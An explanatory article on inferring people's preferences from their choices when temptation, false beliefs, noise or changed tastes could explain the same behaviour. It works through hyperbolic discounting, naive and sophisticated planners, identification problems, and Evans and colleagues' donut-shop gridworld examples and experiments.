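# Inferring preferences from choices when temptation and other explanations fit the same behaviour

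## What a choice can reveal about what someone values

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from what they do. Economists do this when they estimate how patient savers are, cognitive scientists when they study how people read one another's motives, and engineers when they use past clicks to decide which stories a social network should show. But the same choice can have different causes. A person who sets out for a vegetarian cafe and eats a donut on the way may prefer donuts to anything the cafe serves. Or they may have given in to temptation, wrongly believed the cafe was shut, or eaten the donut by mistake. The behaviour looks the same in each case, but whether a friend who wants to please this person should bring donuts depends on which explanation is true.

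### Revealed preference

The most direct way to infer values from choices is revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson wanted to define preference through choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and any appeal to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they ever pick X when Y is also an option. Inferring values this way assumes that people pick the available option they rank highest.

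An observer can check part of that assumption with the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires that someone who picks X when Y is available never pick Y over X from another set that contains both. A person who takes a donut over a salad on Monday and a salad over a donut on Tuesday breaks the axiom, unless Monday's donut and Tuesday's donut count as different options. If "a donut when hungry" and "a donut after lunch" are separate options, the two choices no longer conflict, but the observer can't learn anything about one from the other.

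Sensible people can break the axiom too. In the Encyclopedia's example, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine changes what the visitor knows about the friend.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the further objection that choices depend on beliefs. Picking one of two candies may simply express a liking, but picking a university course depends on what the student thinks it will lead to, and a student with wrong information can choose the course that serves their own aims worse. Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, adds that choices also depend on plans, so false beliefs and poor plans make preferences harder to recover. Most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's view, and still use "preference" to mean something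 in the mind.

### One donut and Bayes' rule

If a choice is only evidence about values, the observer needs a way to weigh it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this with Bayes' rule. They start from a utility function, a set of numbers that say how much a person values each outcome, apart from when it arrives. They then need a rule that turns utilities into behaviour, and since nobody picks the best option every time, they use softmax noise: better options are more likely, but never certain. The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power alpha times its utility. With two options whose utilities differ by D, the better one has probability

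1 / (1 + e^(−alpha × D)).

At alpha = 0 the person chooses at random, and as alpha grows the person picks the better option ever more reliably.

Suppose an observer is considering two hypotheses about a stranger: the donut is worth 2 more to them than the salad, or 2 less. Assume alpha is 1. The prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any choice, is one half. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice under a hypothesis. A donut-lover takes the donut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, and a salad-lover takes it by mistake with probability 0.12. The stranger takes the donut. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the stranger prefers donuts. Three donut choices in a row would raise it to 0.998.

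Now the observer considers a third possibility, initially as likely as the other two, that the person values the salad more but takes a donut within reach with probability 0.88. After the person takes one donut, the probability that they simply value the donut more is 0.88 divided by (0.88 + 0.12 + 0.88), or 0.47.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of taking the donut | After one donut | After ten donuts |
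|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference: donut worth 2 more | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Slip: salad worth 2 more, choice is noisy | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| Temptation: salad worth more, donut within reach | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The figure fell from 0.88 to 0.47 because the observer considered more explanations, not because the stranger behaved differently. Seeing the stranger choose more donuts at the same counter would not raise it back to 0.88, because repeated choices rule out a slip but leave the other two explanations equally likely. After the same observations, an observer who had not considered temptation would be almost certain that the stranger prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues criticise models that treat every departure from the best choice as random error for this reason. They give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Such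 a model may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

The last two columns of the table are small joint posteriors. A joint posterior gives the probability of each combination of the unknowns after seeing the choices. Here the unknowns are which food the person values more and whether temptation is at work. Evans and colleagues compute a joint posterior over five unknowns: the person's beliefs, their utilities, the strength of their discounting, the amount of noise, and a "type" that records whether they discount at all and whether they foresee the consequences. A marginal is the posterior for one quantity, averaged over the rest. After one donut, the marginal probability that the stranger values the salad more is 0.06 + 0.47, or 0.53, which barely favours either food. The joint posterior also shows that the stranger very probably likes donuts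 best if temptation is ruled out, and that almost all the probability for the salad depends on temptation.

### Discounting and reversals

So far temptation is only a number, 0.88, with no explanation of what causes it. The usual explanation is that people give less weight to later outcomes, and how that weight falls with delay determines whether they keep to their plans.

Under exponential discounting, an outcome t periods away is weighted by delta^t, where delta is a constant no greater than 1. Hyperbolic discounting instead gives an outcome at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. The standard example is a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. If k = 1 and dollars are treated as utility, today's $100 is worth 100 and tomorrow's $110 is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the weights become 1/31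 and 1/32. The $100 is then worth 3.2 and the $110 is worth 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But on day 30, the same person prefers the immediate $100. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because the 30-day delay multiplies both values by delta^30, so the larger one stays larger.

Choosing one option for later and another for now is a choice reversal. The reversal is static if the person makes both choices on the same day, and dynamic if the person revises a plan as time passes.

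Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that discounting at a constant rate is the only kind under which a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will always confirm it. Someone in 1956 who divides spending between 1957 and 1958 will agree with that division in 1957 only if the relative weight they give the two years has not changed. Strotz attributed the inconsistency to weight that depends on how far off a date is, not to weight attached to the date itself. A person may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason is as good in March as on the day.

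Hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with, so *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) used a simpler form that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 for altruism between generations. The weights on successive periods are 1, beta × delta, beta × delta², and so on, with beta below 1. Present bias is the extra discount, beta, that applies equally to everything that is not immediate, on top of exponential discounting by delta. With beta = 0.9 and delta = 1, a person prefers $100 now (valued at 100) to $110 tomorrow (valued at 99), but when both payments are a month further off, the person prefers the $110 (99 against 90). In all these models people discount utility, and dollars only stand in for it. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) points out that someone with cash to spare has little reason to care whether an expected paycheck arrives on Friday or on Monday.

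Present bias can be the missing mechanism that explains why someone chooses the donut. Suppose the donut gives 6 units of pleasure at once and does 8 units of harm the next day, and the salad counts as 0. Over the two days, the donut is worth 2 less than the salad. Let beta be 0.5 and delta be 1. At the counter, beta halves the harm to 4, so the donut comes out 2 ahead, and with alpha = 1 the person takes it with probability 0.88, the figure in the table. A day in advance, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so beta halves both and the donut comes out 1 behind. The person then orders the salad with probability 0.73.

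The observer can therefore look for choices made in advance, which can separate temptation from plain preference when seeing the stranger eat ten more donuts could not. Suppose the stranger eats a donut today and also orders a salad for tomorrow. A donut-lover without present bias would order that salad only 12% of the time. Multiplying the likelihoods lowers the probability of plain preference to 0.12 and raises the probability of temptation to 0.75.

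Calling the salad this person's real preference requires a judgement beyond the arithmetic, because at the counter the person does want the donut more. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), concede that the model is premised on a person's preferences at different times disagreeing. They side with the "long-run perspective", roughly what the person would wish for when looking ahead with full information. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased", because calling the behaviour a "bias" assumes that it is a mistake.

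### Naive and sophisticated planners

What a person does depends both on how they discount future rewards and on what they expect themselves to choose later. O'Donoghue and Rabin credit Strotz and Robert Pollak with setting out the two extreme cases. A sophisticated person foresees exactly how their ranking will change as a reward comes near, while a naive person does not foresee that it will change. Both have the same preferences and feel the same temptation, so they differ in how well they forecast their own choices, not in willpower.

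Evans and colleagues model the difference between naive and sophisticated planners through the delay a planner uses when imagining a later choice. A naive planner assumes the later self will weigh the options as they look from today. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero and so imagines the choice as it will feel at the time. In the donut example, a naive person at breakfast puts the chance of eating a donut at lunch at 0.27, while a sophisticated one puts it at 0.88. A partially naive person, who expects a beta of 0.75 when the true value is 0.5, falls in between and expects even odds.

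How people expect to handle temptation affects what they do before they face it. A naive person walks past the donut shop on the way to lunch at the cafe, sure of getting there. A sophisticated person, who expects to give in at the shop, may take another street or look for commitment, which means removing some of their own later options. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that only sophisticated people would want commitment, because naive people don't expect to give in and so see no loss in keeping their options open. Not wanting commitment is therefore weak evidence against present bias, since the person may have no bias or may have a strong one they haven't noticed.

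### Other explanations for the same choices

Temptation reached 0.75 against only two competitors. Add a person who valued the salad more when ordering for tomorrow but is unusually hungry today, give that account the same prior and the same likelihoods, and temptation falls to 0.43. The literature has a good many accounts of this kind:

- Plain preference: the person values the donut more, and any plan for salad was idle talk or a gesture.
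- False belief: the person wanted the cafe and thought it was closed, or thought the donut was something healthier than it is.
- Noise: the person values the salad more and this time chose badly, for no reason that will recur.
- Taste shock: hunger, or a salad eaten the day before, changed what the donut was worth after the person had made the plan.
- Waiting for a better moment: the person still means to go to the cafe and has put it off to a day when going will be easier.
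- Uncertainty about delayed rewards: something promised for later may never arrive, so the person takes what is certain.
- Habit: earlier donuts have changed what today's donut is worth.

Some of these explanations should produce recognisable patterns of choice. Dean (2022) observes in the lecture notes *Time Preferences* that changes of taste should go in all directions. If people keep switching towards whatever is immediate, changing tastes are a less plausible explanation, unless a taste such as thirst or hunger reliably peaks at the moment of choice.

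Uncertainty is harder to dismiss as an explanation. If a promised reward has the same known chance of vanishing each day, a perfectly patient person will discount it exponentially. Suppose instead that the daily chance is constant but unknown to the person. Ericson and Laibson describe how the longer a reward survives, the more likely it is that this chance was small from the start, so the discount rate falls with the horizon, as in hyperbolic discounting. Such a person can choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet choose the $110 when both are delayed by 30 days, which is a static reversal. They need not show a dynamic reversal, because if the promise is still good on day 30, they have learned that the payer is reliable and wait for the $110 as planned.

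### Identification

The question of identification is whether any amount of ideal data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for varieties of identification, but the core idea is simple. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call two settings of a model's parameters observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability. A model is identifiable if no two distinct settings are equivalent. A single quantity within a model can be identifiable even when the whole model is not, if equivalent settings always give that quantity the same value.

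In a softmax model of choice between two foods, the choice probabilities depend only on the product of alpha and the utility gap, so a gap of 2 with alpha = 1 produces exactly the same behaviour as a gap of 1 with alpha = 2. An observer therefore can't learn how much more the person likes the donut, however many choices they see. They can still learn which food the person likes more, as long as alpha is above zero and temptation is not among the hypotheses. If temptation is included, the choices no longer determine even the ranking. Plain preference and temptation are observationally equivalent for choices at the counter, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, and the 0.50 in the table is the observer's prior.

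Two hypotheses can predict the same choices even when they weren't contrived to do so. Dean describes a model by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson in which people don't discount the future but see it less clearly. They perceive each future reward as a noisy signal, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. A reasonable person adjusts such a signal towards a prior guess, which is zero here. On average, the adjusted value is the true value times 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is now the ratio of the noise variance at one period's delay to the variance of the prior. This is the hyperbolic discounting formula, although nobody in the model is impatient or tempted. Ericson and Laibson note that such people would have no desire for commitment, so the two explanations predict the same choices between dated rewards but different choices once people can restrict their own options.

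Saving is another case, which Dean credits to Robert Barro. If utility is logarithmic, so that each 1% rise in spending adds the same amount of utility, an observer who sees only income, interest rates and spending cannot tell present-biased savers from exponential ones. Over a long horizon, someone with beta = 0.6 and delta = 0.99 spends about 1.7% of lifetime wealth each period, the same as an exponential saver with delta of about 0.983. With a more general utility curve, the observer has three unknowns (beta, delta and the curvature) but only two measurements, how spending responds to income and how it responds to interest rates. Dean concludes that a third measurement has to come from somewhere else, and economists have looked for one in, for example, how people divide their spending among several goods.

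## A walk to a vegetarian cafe that ends at a donut shop

When someone chooses food at a counter, an observer sees only what they pick. Evans and colleagues study a person who walks through a small town to find lunch. Here the observer also sees the route, which suggests where the person was heading before they stopped to eat.

### The route

The town is a grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice knows the town and moves one square at a time. D1 is slightly nearer to her starting point than D2, but D2 is beside the shortest route to the cafe. Alice follows that route until she is next to D2, then turns left and eats a donut.

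*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, a later online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, sets out the same problem on a grid. D1 is four steps from the start, D2 is five and the cafe is seven. The walker goes four squares up the street, where D2 is one step away and the cafe is three, and then goes into D2.

This route is inefficient whatever Alice likes best. If she wanted a donut, she could have had the same donut one step sooner at D1. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. So plain preference, which was a perfectly good explanation of a donut at a counter, can't explain the walk without some help. Several additions would do it:

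- Alice likes the cafe more and gave in to temptation when she came close to D2.
- She likes donuts more and did not know about D1.
- She likes donuts more and thinks D2 makes better ones.
- She meant to go to the cafe, and on the way she got hungrier or learned something that changed her mind.
- She made a mistake, either in walking past D1 or in turning into D2.

Evans and colleagues first assume that Alice has accurate beliefs and that the two branches are identical. Under those assumptions, they find that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive about her own discounting.

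How noisy Alice's choices would have to be to explain her route depends on how much utility the mistake loses. In one of its examples, the textbook subtracts 0.1 units of utility per step and sets alpha, the reliability of choice, to 100. A donut-lover who heads for D2 instead of D1 walks one extra step and loses 0.1. With softmax noise, this mistake happens with probability 1/(1 + e^10), or about once in 22,000 walks. At alpha = 10, it happens on 27% of walks. An observer who thinks people usually take the shorter way therefore needs temptation, or something like it, to explain Alice's route, while one who thinks people are careless about small detours has little need of it.

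### How the model plans a walk

To say what a tempted person would do, the model has to say how that person plans. Let U(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in place s, and let d be the delay, the number of steps between now and that action. Evans and colleagues define the expected utility of the action as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

The first term is the hyperbolically discounted reward from the action itself. The second is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next place and a′ is what Alice expects to do there. The formula is recursive, so calculating the value of one step requires calculating the value of the steps after it, until the walk ends. Alice chooses action a with probability C(a; s, d), given by a softmax over the utilities EU(s, a, d). Whenever she actually takes a step, d is 0.

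Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay they use to predict a′. A naive Alice draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1), and a sophisticated Alice draws it from C(s′, 0).

Suppose a visit to the cafe is worth 9 to Alice and a donut is worth 5, that both rewards come on arrival, and that k = 1. Ignore noise and the small cost of walking. At the start, the donut at D1 is four steps away and has a discounted value of 5/5, or 1. The cafe is seven steps away and has a discounted value of 9/8, or 1.125, so she sets out for the cafe. A naive Alice predicts her choice at the turning beside D2 using delays counted from the start, five steps for the donut and seven for the cafe. She compares 5/6 with 9/8 and expects to walk on. When she reaches the turning, the delays are one step and three, so the donut is worth 5/2, or 2.5, and the cafe is worth 9/4, or 2.25. She now prefers the donut.

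A sophisticated Alice with the same tastes would do that last sum before leaving, and would look for another way to the cafe.

The switch comes from the shape of the hyperbolic curve. In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues plot a hyperbolic curve next to an exponential one. On the hyperbolic curve, the first step of delay removes two thirds of a reward's value, while going from four steps to five removes less than a fifth. On the exponential curve, the reward loses half its value at every step. With hyperbolic discounting, the extra distance to the cafe therefore hardly counts against it at the start of the walk but counts heavily against it at the turning.

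In the full model, each restaurant gives an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later. The textbook describes these as how good the food tastes and how good the person feels after eating it. Alice may also be unsure what is open. If so, she assigns a probability to each possible state of the town, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule when she sees something new, and uses them to average expected utility over the states.

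An observer who wants to explain Alice's walk has the model's five unknowns to work out: her beliefs p, utilities U, type Y, discount strength k and reliability alpha. Writing θ for a combination of all five, the joint posterior is

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of the steps Alice took. Delays drop out of this product because they matter only in the future Alice imagines, and she takes every real step at d = 0. Evans and colleagues give each unknown an independent uniform prior over a bounded range, divide the ranges into a grid, and calculate the probability of every combination of values. They wrote the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language that can infer from observed actions the settings that could have produced them.

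### Which utilities produce the walk

With five unknowns, it is hard to see what the walk implies, but a smaller version can be solved by hand. Suppose the cafe is six steps from the start and the town's only donut shop is on the way, three steps along. On arrival, a donut is worth D and the cafe is worth V. Let k = 1, and leave out noise and any penalty for walking. The observer also needs to know that Alice set out for the cafe, not the shop. In the full grid, the evidence for this is that she walks away from D1. Here, suppose she announced it.

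At the start, the donut is three steps away and worth D/4, while the cafe is six steps away and worth V/7. A naive Alice sets out for the cafe only if V/7 is greater than D/4, which means V is more than 1.75 times D.

At the shop door, the donut is immediate and worth D. The cafe is still three steps away and worth V/4. She gives in only if V is less than 4D.

So the walk requires

1.75 × D < V < 4 × D.

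Alice would have planned on a donut from the beginning if the cafe were worth less than that, and she would have passed the shop if it were worth more. Someone who likes the cafe and a donut about equally would therefore not change plans on the way, and neither would someone who likes the cafe ten times as much.

The lower limit on V/D is (1 + 6k)/(1 + 3k) and the upper limit is 1 + 3k, so the gap between them is 9k²/(1 + 3k). At k = 0 both limits equal 1, because without discounting Alice's decisions to set out and to stop depend on the same comparison. The gap also disappears under exponential discounting, however impatient Alice is. Both limits are then 1/delta³, because the cafe is three steps further than the donut both at the start and at the shop. Impatience alone can therefore make her eat a donut, but not after setting out for the cafe.

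| k | Sets out for the cafe if V/D is above | Gives in if V/D is below | Share of (V, D) pairs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.75 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 4 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.86 | 7 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.92 | 13 | 22% |

The last column, which the subsection after next uses, assumes that every pair of values between 0 and 10 is equally likely. As k grows, the lower limit approaches 2, the ratio of the two distances, but never passes it. The upper limit rises by 3 for each unit increase in k. Strong discounting can therefore explain why someone stops for a donut despite valuing the cafe many times more.

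This makes the utilities and the discount strength hard to separate. If Alice values the cafe three times as much as the donut, k must be above 2/3 to explain the walk. If she values it only one and a half times as much, k must be between 1/6 and 1/3. The observer can't tell from one walk whether Alice likes the cafe a lot and has a serious weakness for whatever is near, or likes it mildly and has a mild weakness.

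The conditions for the walk are stricter in the full grid than in the small version. With k = 1 and all rewards on arrival, the same calculation gives a band from 1.6 to 2, and for k below 0.2 no values of V and D produce the walk. This is because D2 is one step off the route, so Alice has to decide at the turning, when delay halves the donut's value.

Delayed utilities again widen the range of cafe values that fit this walk. If a donut is worth 2 in total and all of it comes on arrival, the cafe's value V has to be between 3.2 and 4. If the donut instead gives 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, its total is still 2, but it is worth 6/5 − 4/6, or 0.53, at D1 as seen from the start, and 6/2 − 4/3, or 1.67, at D2 as seen from the turning. The cafe is worth V/8 from the start and V/4 from the turning, so V can now be anywhere between 4.3 and 6.7. Food that is pleasant at first and unpleasant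 later is more attractive close up than its total value would suggest, so a wider range of people would change course for it.

### Why the ratio is known and the amounts are not

Both conditions in the small version compare a fraction of V with a fraction of D. Doubling V and D together changes neither comparison, so the walk limits their ratio but not their size. On a chart with D along the bottom and V up the side, the pairs that fit form a wedge from the origin between the lines V = 1.75 × D and V = 4 × D.

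Suppose the observer starts with every pair between 0 and 10 equally likely, sees the walk and knows that k = 1. The middle 90% of the posterior for each quantity is then:

- V/D: 1.8 to 3.8
- V: 2.2 to 9.7
- D: 0.8 to 4.8

The ratio is known to within a factor of about two, but the range for V spans more than a factor of four and the range for D nearly a factor of six. Looking only at these two marginals could also mislead, because they don't rule out combinations of values that the joint posterior does. For example, a cafe worth 3 and a donut worth 4 are each plausible, but a person with both values would never have set out for the cafe.

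A friend choosing where to take Alice for lunch needs only the ranking, and if temptation is the right explanation, the cafe ranks above the donut shop for every pair in the wedge. To decide whether the cafe is worth a half-hour drive, the friend also needs to know how much Alice values it compared with half an hour. They would have to see her trade the cafe against time, or against something else whose value to her they already know.

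Evans and colleagues plot the corresponding posterior over the full grid of the two utilities, each running from 0 to 10, with darker squares for more probable pairs. The cafe has to be worth more than the donut, or Alice wouldn't have headed for it, but not too much more, or she wouldn't have stopped at the donut shop. They hold her type, k and alpha fixed, so the plot is a slice through the joint posterior. It shows what Alice values if she is a naive discounter, but not how likely she is to be one.

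Noise also blurs the edges of the wedge, since a noisy Alice sometimes takes the walk when her utilities lie just outside it. With alpha fixed, the amounts matter as well as their ratio. Treat the small version as two softmax choices, one at the start and one at the shop, with alpha and k both equal to 1. If V = 2.5 and D = 1, Alice sets out for the cafe with probability 0.53 and then gives in with probability 0.59, so the whole walk has probability 0.31. If V = 10 and D = 4, the ratio is the same, but the whole walk has probability 0.50 because larger gaps in utility make her choices more reliable. The observer can therefore learn something about the amounts, but only as much as they already know about alpha. If alpha is also unknown, they can't learn the amounts from the walk, just as they couldn't at the counter.

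### The cost of a narrow band

If Alice was tempted, her utilities must fall within the band. That counts against temptation as an explanation, because most people's utilities might not fall there. We can use the small version with made-up priors to illustrate how much it counts, but the answer is not a result from the paper.

Let V and D be independent and uniform between 0 and 10. V is above 1.75 × D in 28.6% of pairs and above 4 × D in 12.5%, so about 16% of pairs fall in the band between them. A naive discounter with k = 1 and utilities drawn this way therefore takes Alice's walk about one time in six. The rest of the time, they either set out for a donut from the start or reach the cafe.

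A rival explanation from the full grid is that Alice prefers donuts and did not know about D1, so D2 is the nearest donut shop she knows of. Under this explanation, she takes the walk whenever D is greater than V, which is true in 50% of the square. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.24 for temptation and 0.76 for ignorance of D1.

A naive discounter might have done several other things, depending on their exact tastes, so this walk is weaker evidence for naive discounting than for an explanation under which half of all tastes lead to it. The comparison includes this penalty without anyone adding it by hand. Evans and colleagues say this is why temptation did worse as an explanation than false belief and plain preference, both in their model and among human judges, when there was no information about Alice's earlier choices.

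The penalty on temptation is easy to overrate, though, because explaining Alice's choice by ignorance of D1 means assuming that she could have missed a donut shop four steps from where she started. With the shares above, temptation is the more probable explanation if naive discounters are more than about three times as common as people who don't know their nearest donut shop. That ratio seems unlikely among tourists, but it may well hold among people who have worked on the street for ten years.

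The result also depends on the range of utilities the observer allows. If V runs from 0 to 20 while D still runs from 0 to 10, the band holds 31% of the pairs and the region where the donut is worth more holds 25%. The band is now the larger region, although Alice's behaviour and the two explanations are unchanged. An observer who is unsure what range to use should not rely heavily on a penalty of this size.

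Evidence about Alice's tastes has a clearer effect. If the observer knows that she values the cafe more than donuts, they can rule out the half of the square where D is greater than V. This eliminates the explanation that she prefers donuts and didn't know about D1, and the band contains 32% of the remaining pairs.

### How people explained the walk

Evans and colleagues set up their first experiment in roughly this way. They recruited 120 people and split them into two groups. One group judged Alice's walk, and the other judged a walk in which a person takes a long route to the cafe. Before judging the walk, all participants saw two earlier episodes in which the same person took an efficient route to the cafe. Participants also knew that the person had accurate knowledge of the town.

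In a pilot study, people described in their own words why the person had walked that way, and the researchers took four of the most common answers. People in the main experiment then scored each answer from 1 to 3 for plausibility. For Alice's walk, the four answers were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the cafe was too far. Temptation got the highest average score. In the other group, the explanation that the person was avoiding temptation scored highest.

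Alice's route gives good reason for that ranking. After eating at the cafe twice, she might well have wanted a change, but she could have gone to D1, the nearer donut shop, for that. She could also have gone to D1 if she simply preferred donuts, and the two earlier lunches make that preference less likely. The cafe may have been too far, but she knew the distance before she set out. Temptation explains both why she didn't eat at the cafe and why she walked away from D1, while the other accounts explain only the first.

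But the design had also ruled out the strongest competing explanation, that Alice was unaware of D1, because people knew that her knowledge was accurate. The earlier episodes had shown them that she liked the cafe. The experiment shows that people explain the walk by temptation once they know those two things, but not that they would think of temptation first.

The scores also can't be checked against a correct answer, because Alice is a figure on a map and has no tastes except those people read into her path. Evans and colleagues use human judgement as the standard because they assume people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations, and they say finding alternatives is a priority for later work. Some separate evidence supports the assumption that people reason backwards from choices to preferences. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse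 decision-making*, a model that reasons this way matched the inferences people drew, and one experiment found that people did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly. Still, people could agree with one another and with the model and all be too quick to see temptation. Stopping for a donut on the way to a vegetarian cafe is a familiar story, which may account for some of the high scores.

The four answers also leave out the possibility that Alice changed her mind on the way. She might have set out intending to eat at the cafe, then smelled fresh donuts and decided that today they would be unusually good. Or she might have become hungrier. Either would explain why she passed D1 but stopped at D2. The textbook discusses a similar possibility for a smoker who keeps trying to quit, and objects that a change of belief requires an observation, whereas a craving changes what the smoker wants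 without giving him new information about the world. That objection is persuasive for the smoker, who has known the facts for years. It is less persuasive for Alice, who might have learned something at the turning, and it doesn't rule out that she got hungrier.

Moving the shop would help to tell these apart. In the small version, suppose Alice values the cafe 2.5 times as much as a donut, and k = 1. When the shop door is on her road, the donut is worth D to her and the cafe 0.625 × D, so she goes in. When the shop is one step off the road, the donut is worth only 0.5 × D, so she walks on to the cafe. Someone who had come to want the donut more, whether from hunger or the smell of baking, would take the extra step unless they also discounted steeply. So if Alice stops when the shop is on her road but walks on when it is one step away, the observer has evidence of temptation that watching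 her repeat the original walk would not provide.

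## A detour around the donut shop, and a record of mixed choices

Alice set out for the cafe without foreseeing that she would want a donut on the way. Evans and colleagues describe a second walker, Beth, who has similar tastes and discounts the future in the same way, but foresees the temptation. She takes a longer route to avoid D2 and eats at the cafe. An observer who knows nothing about Beth sees only someone walking further than necessary to get lunch.

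### Reasons for the longer route

There are at least four possible explanations:

- Beth expects to give in if she passes D2, so she stays away from it.
- She was heading for the noodle shop, which is on the longer route. She thought it was open, found it closed and went on to the cafe.
- She likes the walk.
- She took the longer route by mistake.

If Beth took the same route every day, the observer could rule out a mistake but not the other explanations. The observer could learn more by closing D2 for the day and letting Beth know, or by putting up a sign at her starting point saying that the noodle shop is shut.

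| Explanation | Route if D2 is closed | Route if she knows the noodle shop is shut |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding temptation | Short | Long |
| Heading for noodles | Long | Short |
| Likes the walk | Long | Long |
| Mistake | Usually short | Usually short |

If the cafe is Beth's next choice after noodles, each explanation predicts a different pair of routes. An observer who has seen only the original walk has to spread probability over all four explanations.

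### Liking noodles and thinking the shop is open

Evans and colleagues plot a joint posterior over how much Beth values the noodle shop and how likely she thought it was to be open. If she was confident it was open, her route makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she had no reason to go there. If she thought it was closed, her liking for noodles doesn't help explain the route, because she wasn't walking that way for noodles.

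Suppose the extra walk to check the noodle shop lowers Beth's utility by 0.2, and she can still eat at the cafe if the shop is closed. If she thinks the shop is open with probability p, then, ignoring discounting, the trip is worthwhile when p times the difference in utility between noodles and the cafe is more than 0.2. The difference must be more than about 0.22 if p = 0.9, and more than 4 if p = 0.05.

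The next example uses made-up numbers to show what the joint posterior adds to the marginal. Beth either prefers noodles to the cafe or doesn't, and she either thought the shop was open or knew it was closed. All four combinations start equally likely. She takes the long route with probability 0.6 if she prefers noodles and thought the shop was open, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. After seeing her take it, the observer puts the marginal probability that she prefers noodles at 0.78. If a neighbour then says that Beth knew the shop was closed, the probability falls back to 0.5, and if the neighbour says she thought it was open, it rises to 0.86. An observer who had kept only the marginal couldn't make either update.

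### Why a very high value for the cafe fits badly

Evans and colleagues' other joint posterior plot for Beth's route covers the cafe's utility, from about 4 to 16, and the discount strength k, from 0 to 2. The route is most probable when the two are in balance.

The small town from Alice's walk shows why. The cafe is six steps away and the only donut shop is on the road to it, three steps along. Now add another road to the cafe that takes eight steps and avoids the shop. A donut is worth D, the cafe is worth V, and Beth makes no mistakes. She knows that at the shop door she will compare D with V/(1 + 3k), and will go in if D is larger. In that case the short road really leads to a donut three steps away, which is worth D/(1 + 3k) to her at the start. The long road leads to the cafe in eight steps, which is worth V/(1 + 8k). She takes the long road if

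(1 + 8k)/(1 + 3k) < V/D < 1 + 3k.

Below the lower limit, the cafe isn't worth the longer walk. Above the upper limit, she can walk past the shop safely, so she has no reason to avoid it.

| Cafe's value relative to a donut (V/D) | Values of k that produce the detour |
|---|---|
| 1.67 or less | None |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.5 |
| 3 | Above 0.67 |
| 5 | Above 1.33 |
| 8 | Above 2.33 |

If Beth values the cafe only slightly more than a donut, no discount strength k explains the detour. Any k large enough to make her give in at the shop also makes eight steps too far to walk for the cafe. If she values the cafe eight times as much, k has to be above 2.33, because with a smaller k she would walk past the shop.

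Noise can still explain the detour when the cafe is worth a lot, but the explanation becomes less plausible as that value rises. Let k = 1 and a donut be worth 1. A cafe worth 8 is then worth 8/7 by the short road and 8/9 by the long one. With alpha = 10, Beth takes the long road by mistake 7% of the time. If the cafe is worth 16, the gap between the roads doubles and she makes this mistake only 0.6% of the time.

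Here, a longer walk to the cafe suggests a stronger liking for it only up to a point, because someone who liked the cafe enough would have taken the short road.

### How people explained the two routes

In their second experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's route in their own words and 40 to explain Beth's. Unlike participants in the first experiment, these people saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the walker knew the town. The researchers also closed the noodle shop on Beth's map and allowed D1 and D2 to differ in quality on Alice's.

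The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". They then matched the common answers to settings of the model:

| Explanation | Setting in the model |
|---|---|
| Alice didn't know that D1 was open | She gives it a probability below 0.15 of being open |
| Beth thought the noodle shop was open | She gives it a probability above 0.85 of being open |
| Alice prefers D2's donuts to D1's | D2 has a higher utility than D1 |
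| The walker gave in to temptation or avoided it | The walker is naive or sophisticated |

For both routes, false belief and preference scored higher than temptation, among people and in the model. Temptation scored lower in the model because it again requires a narrow range of utilities. In the small town with k = 1, only about 10% of pairs of utilities between 0 and 10 lead to Beth's detour.

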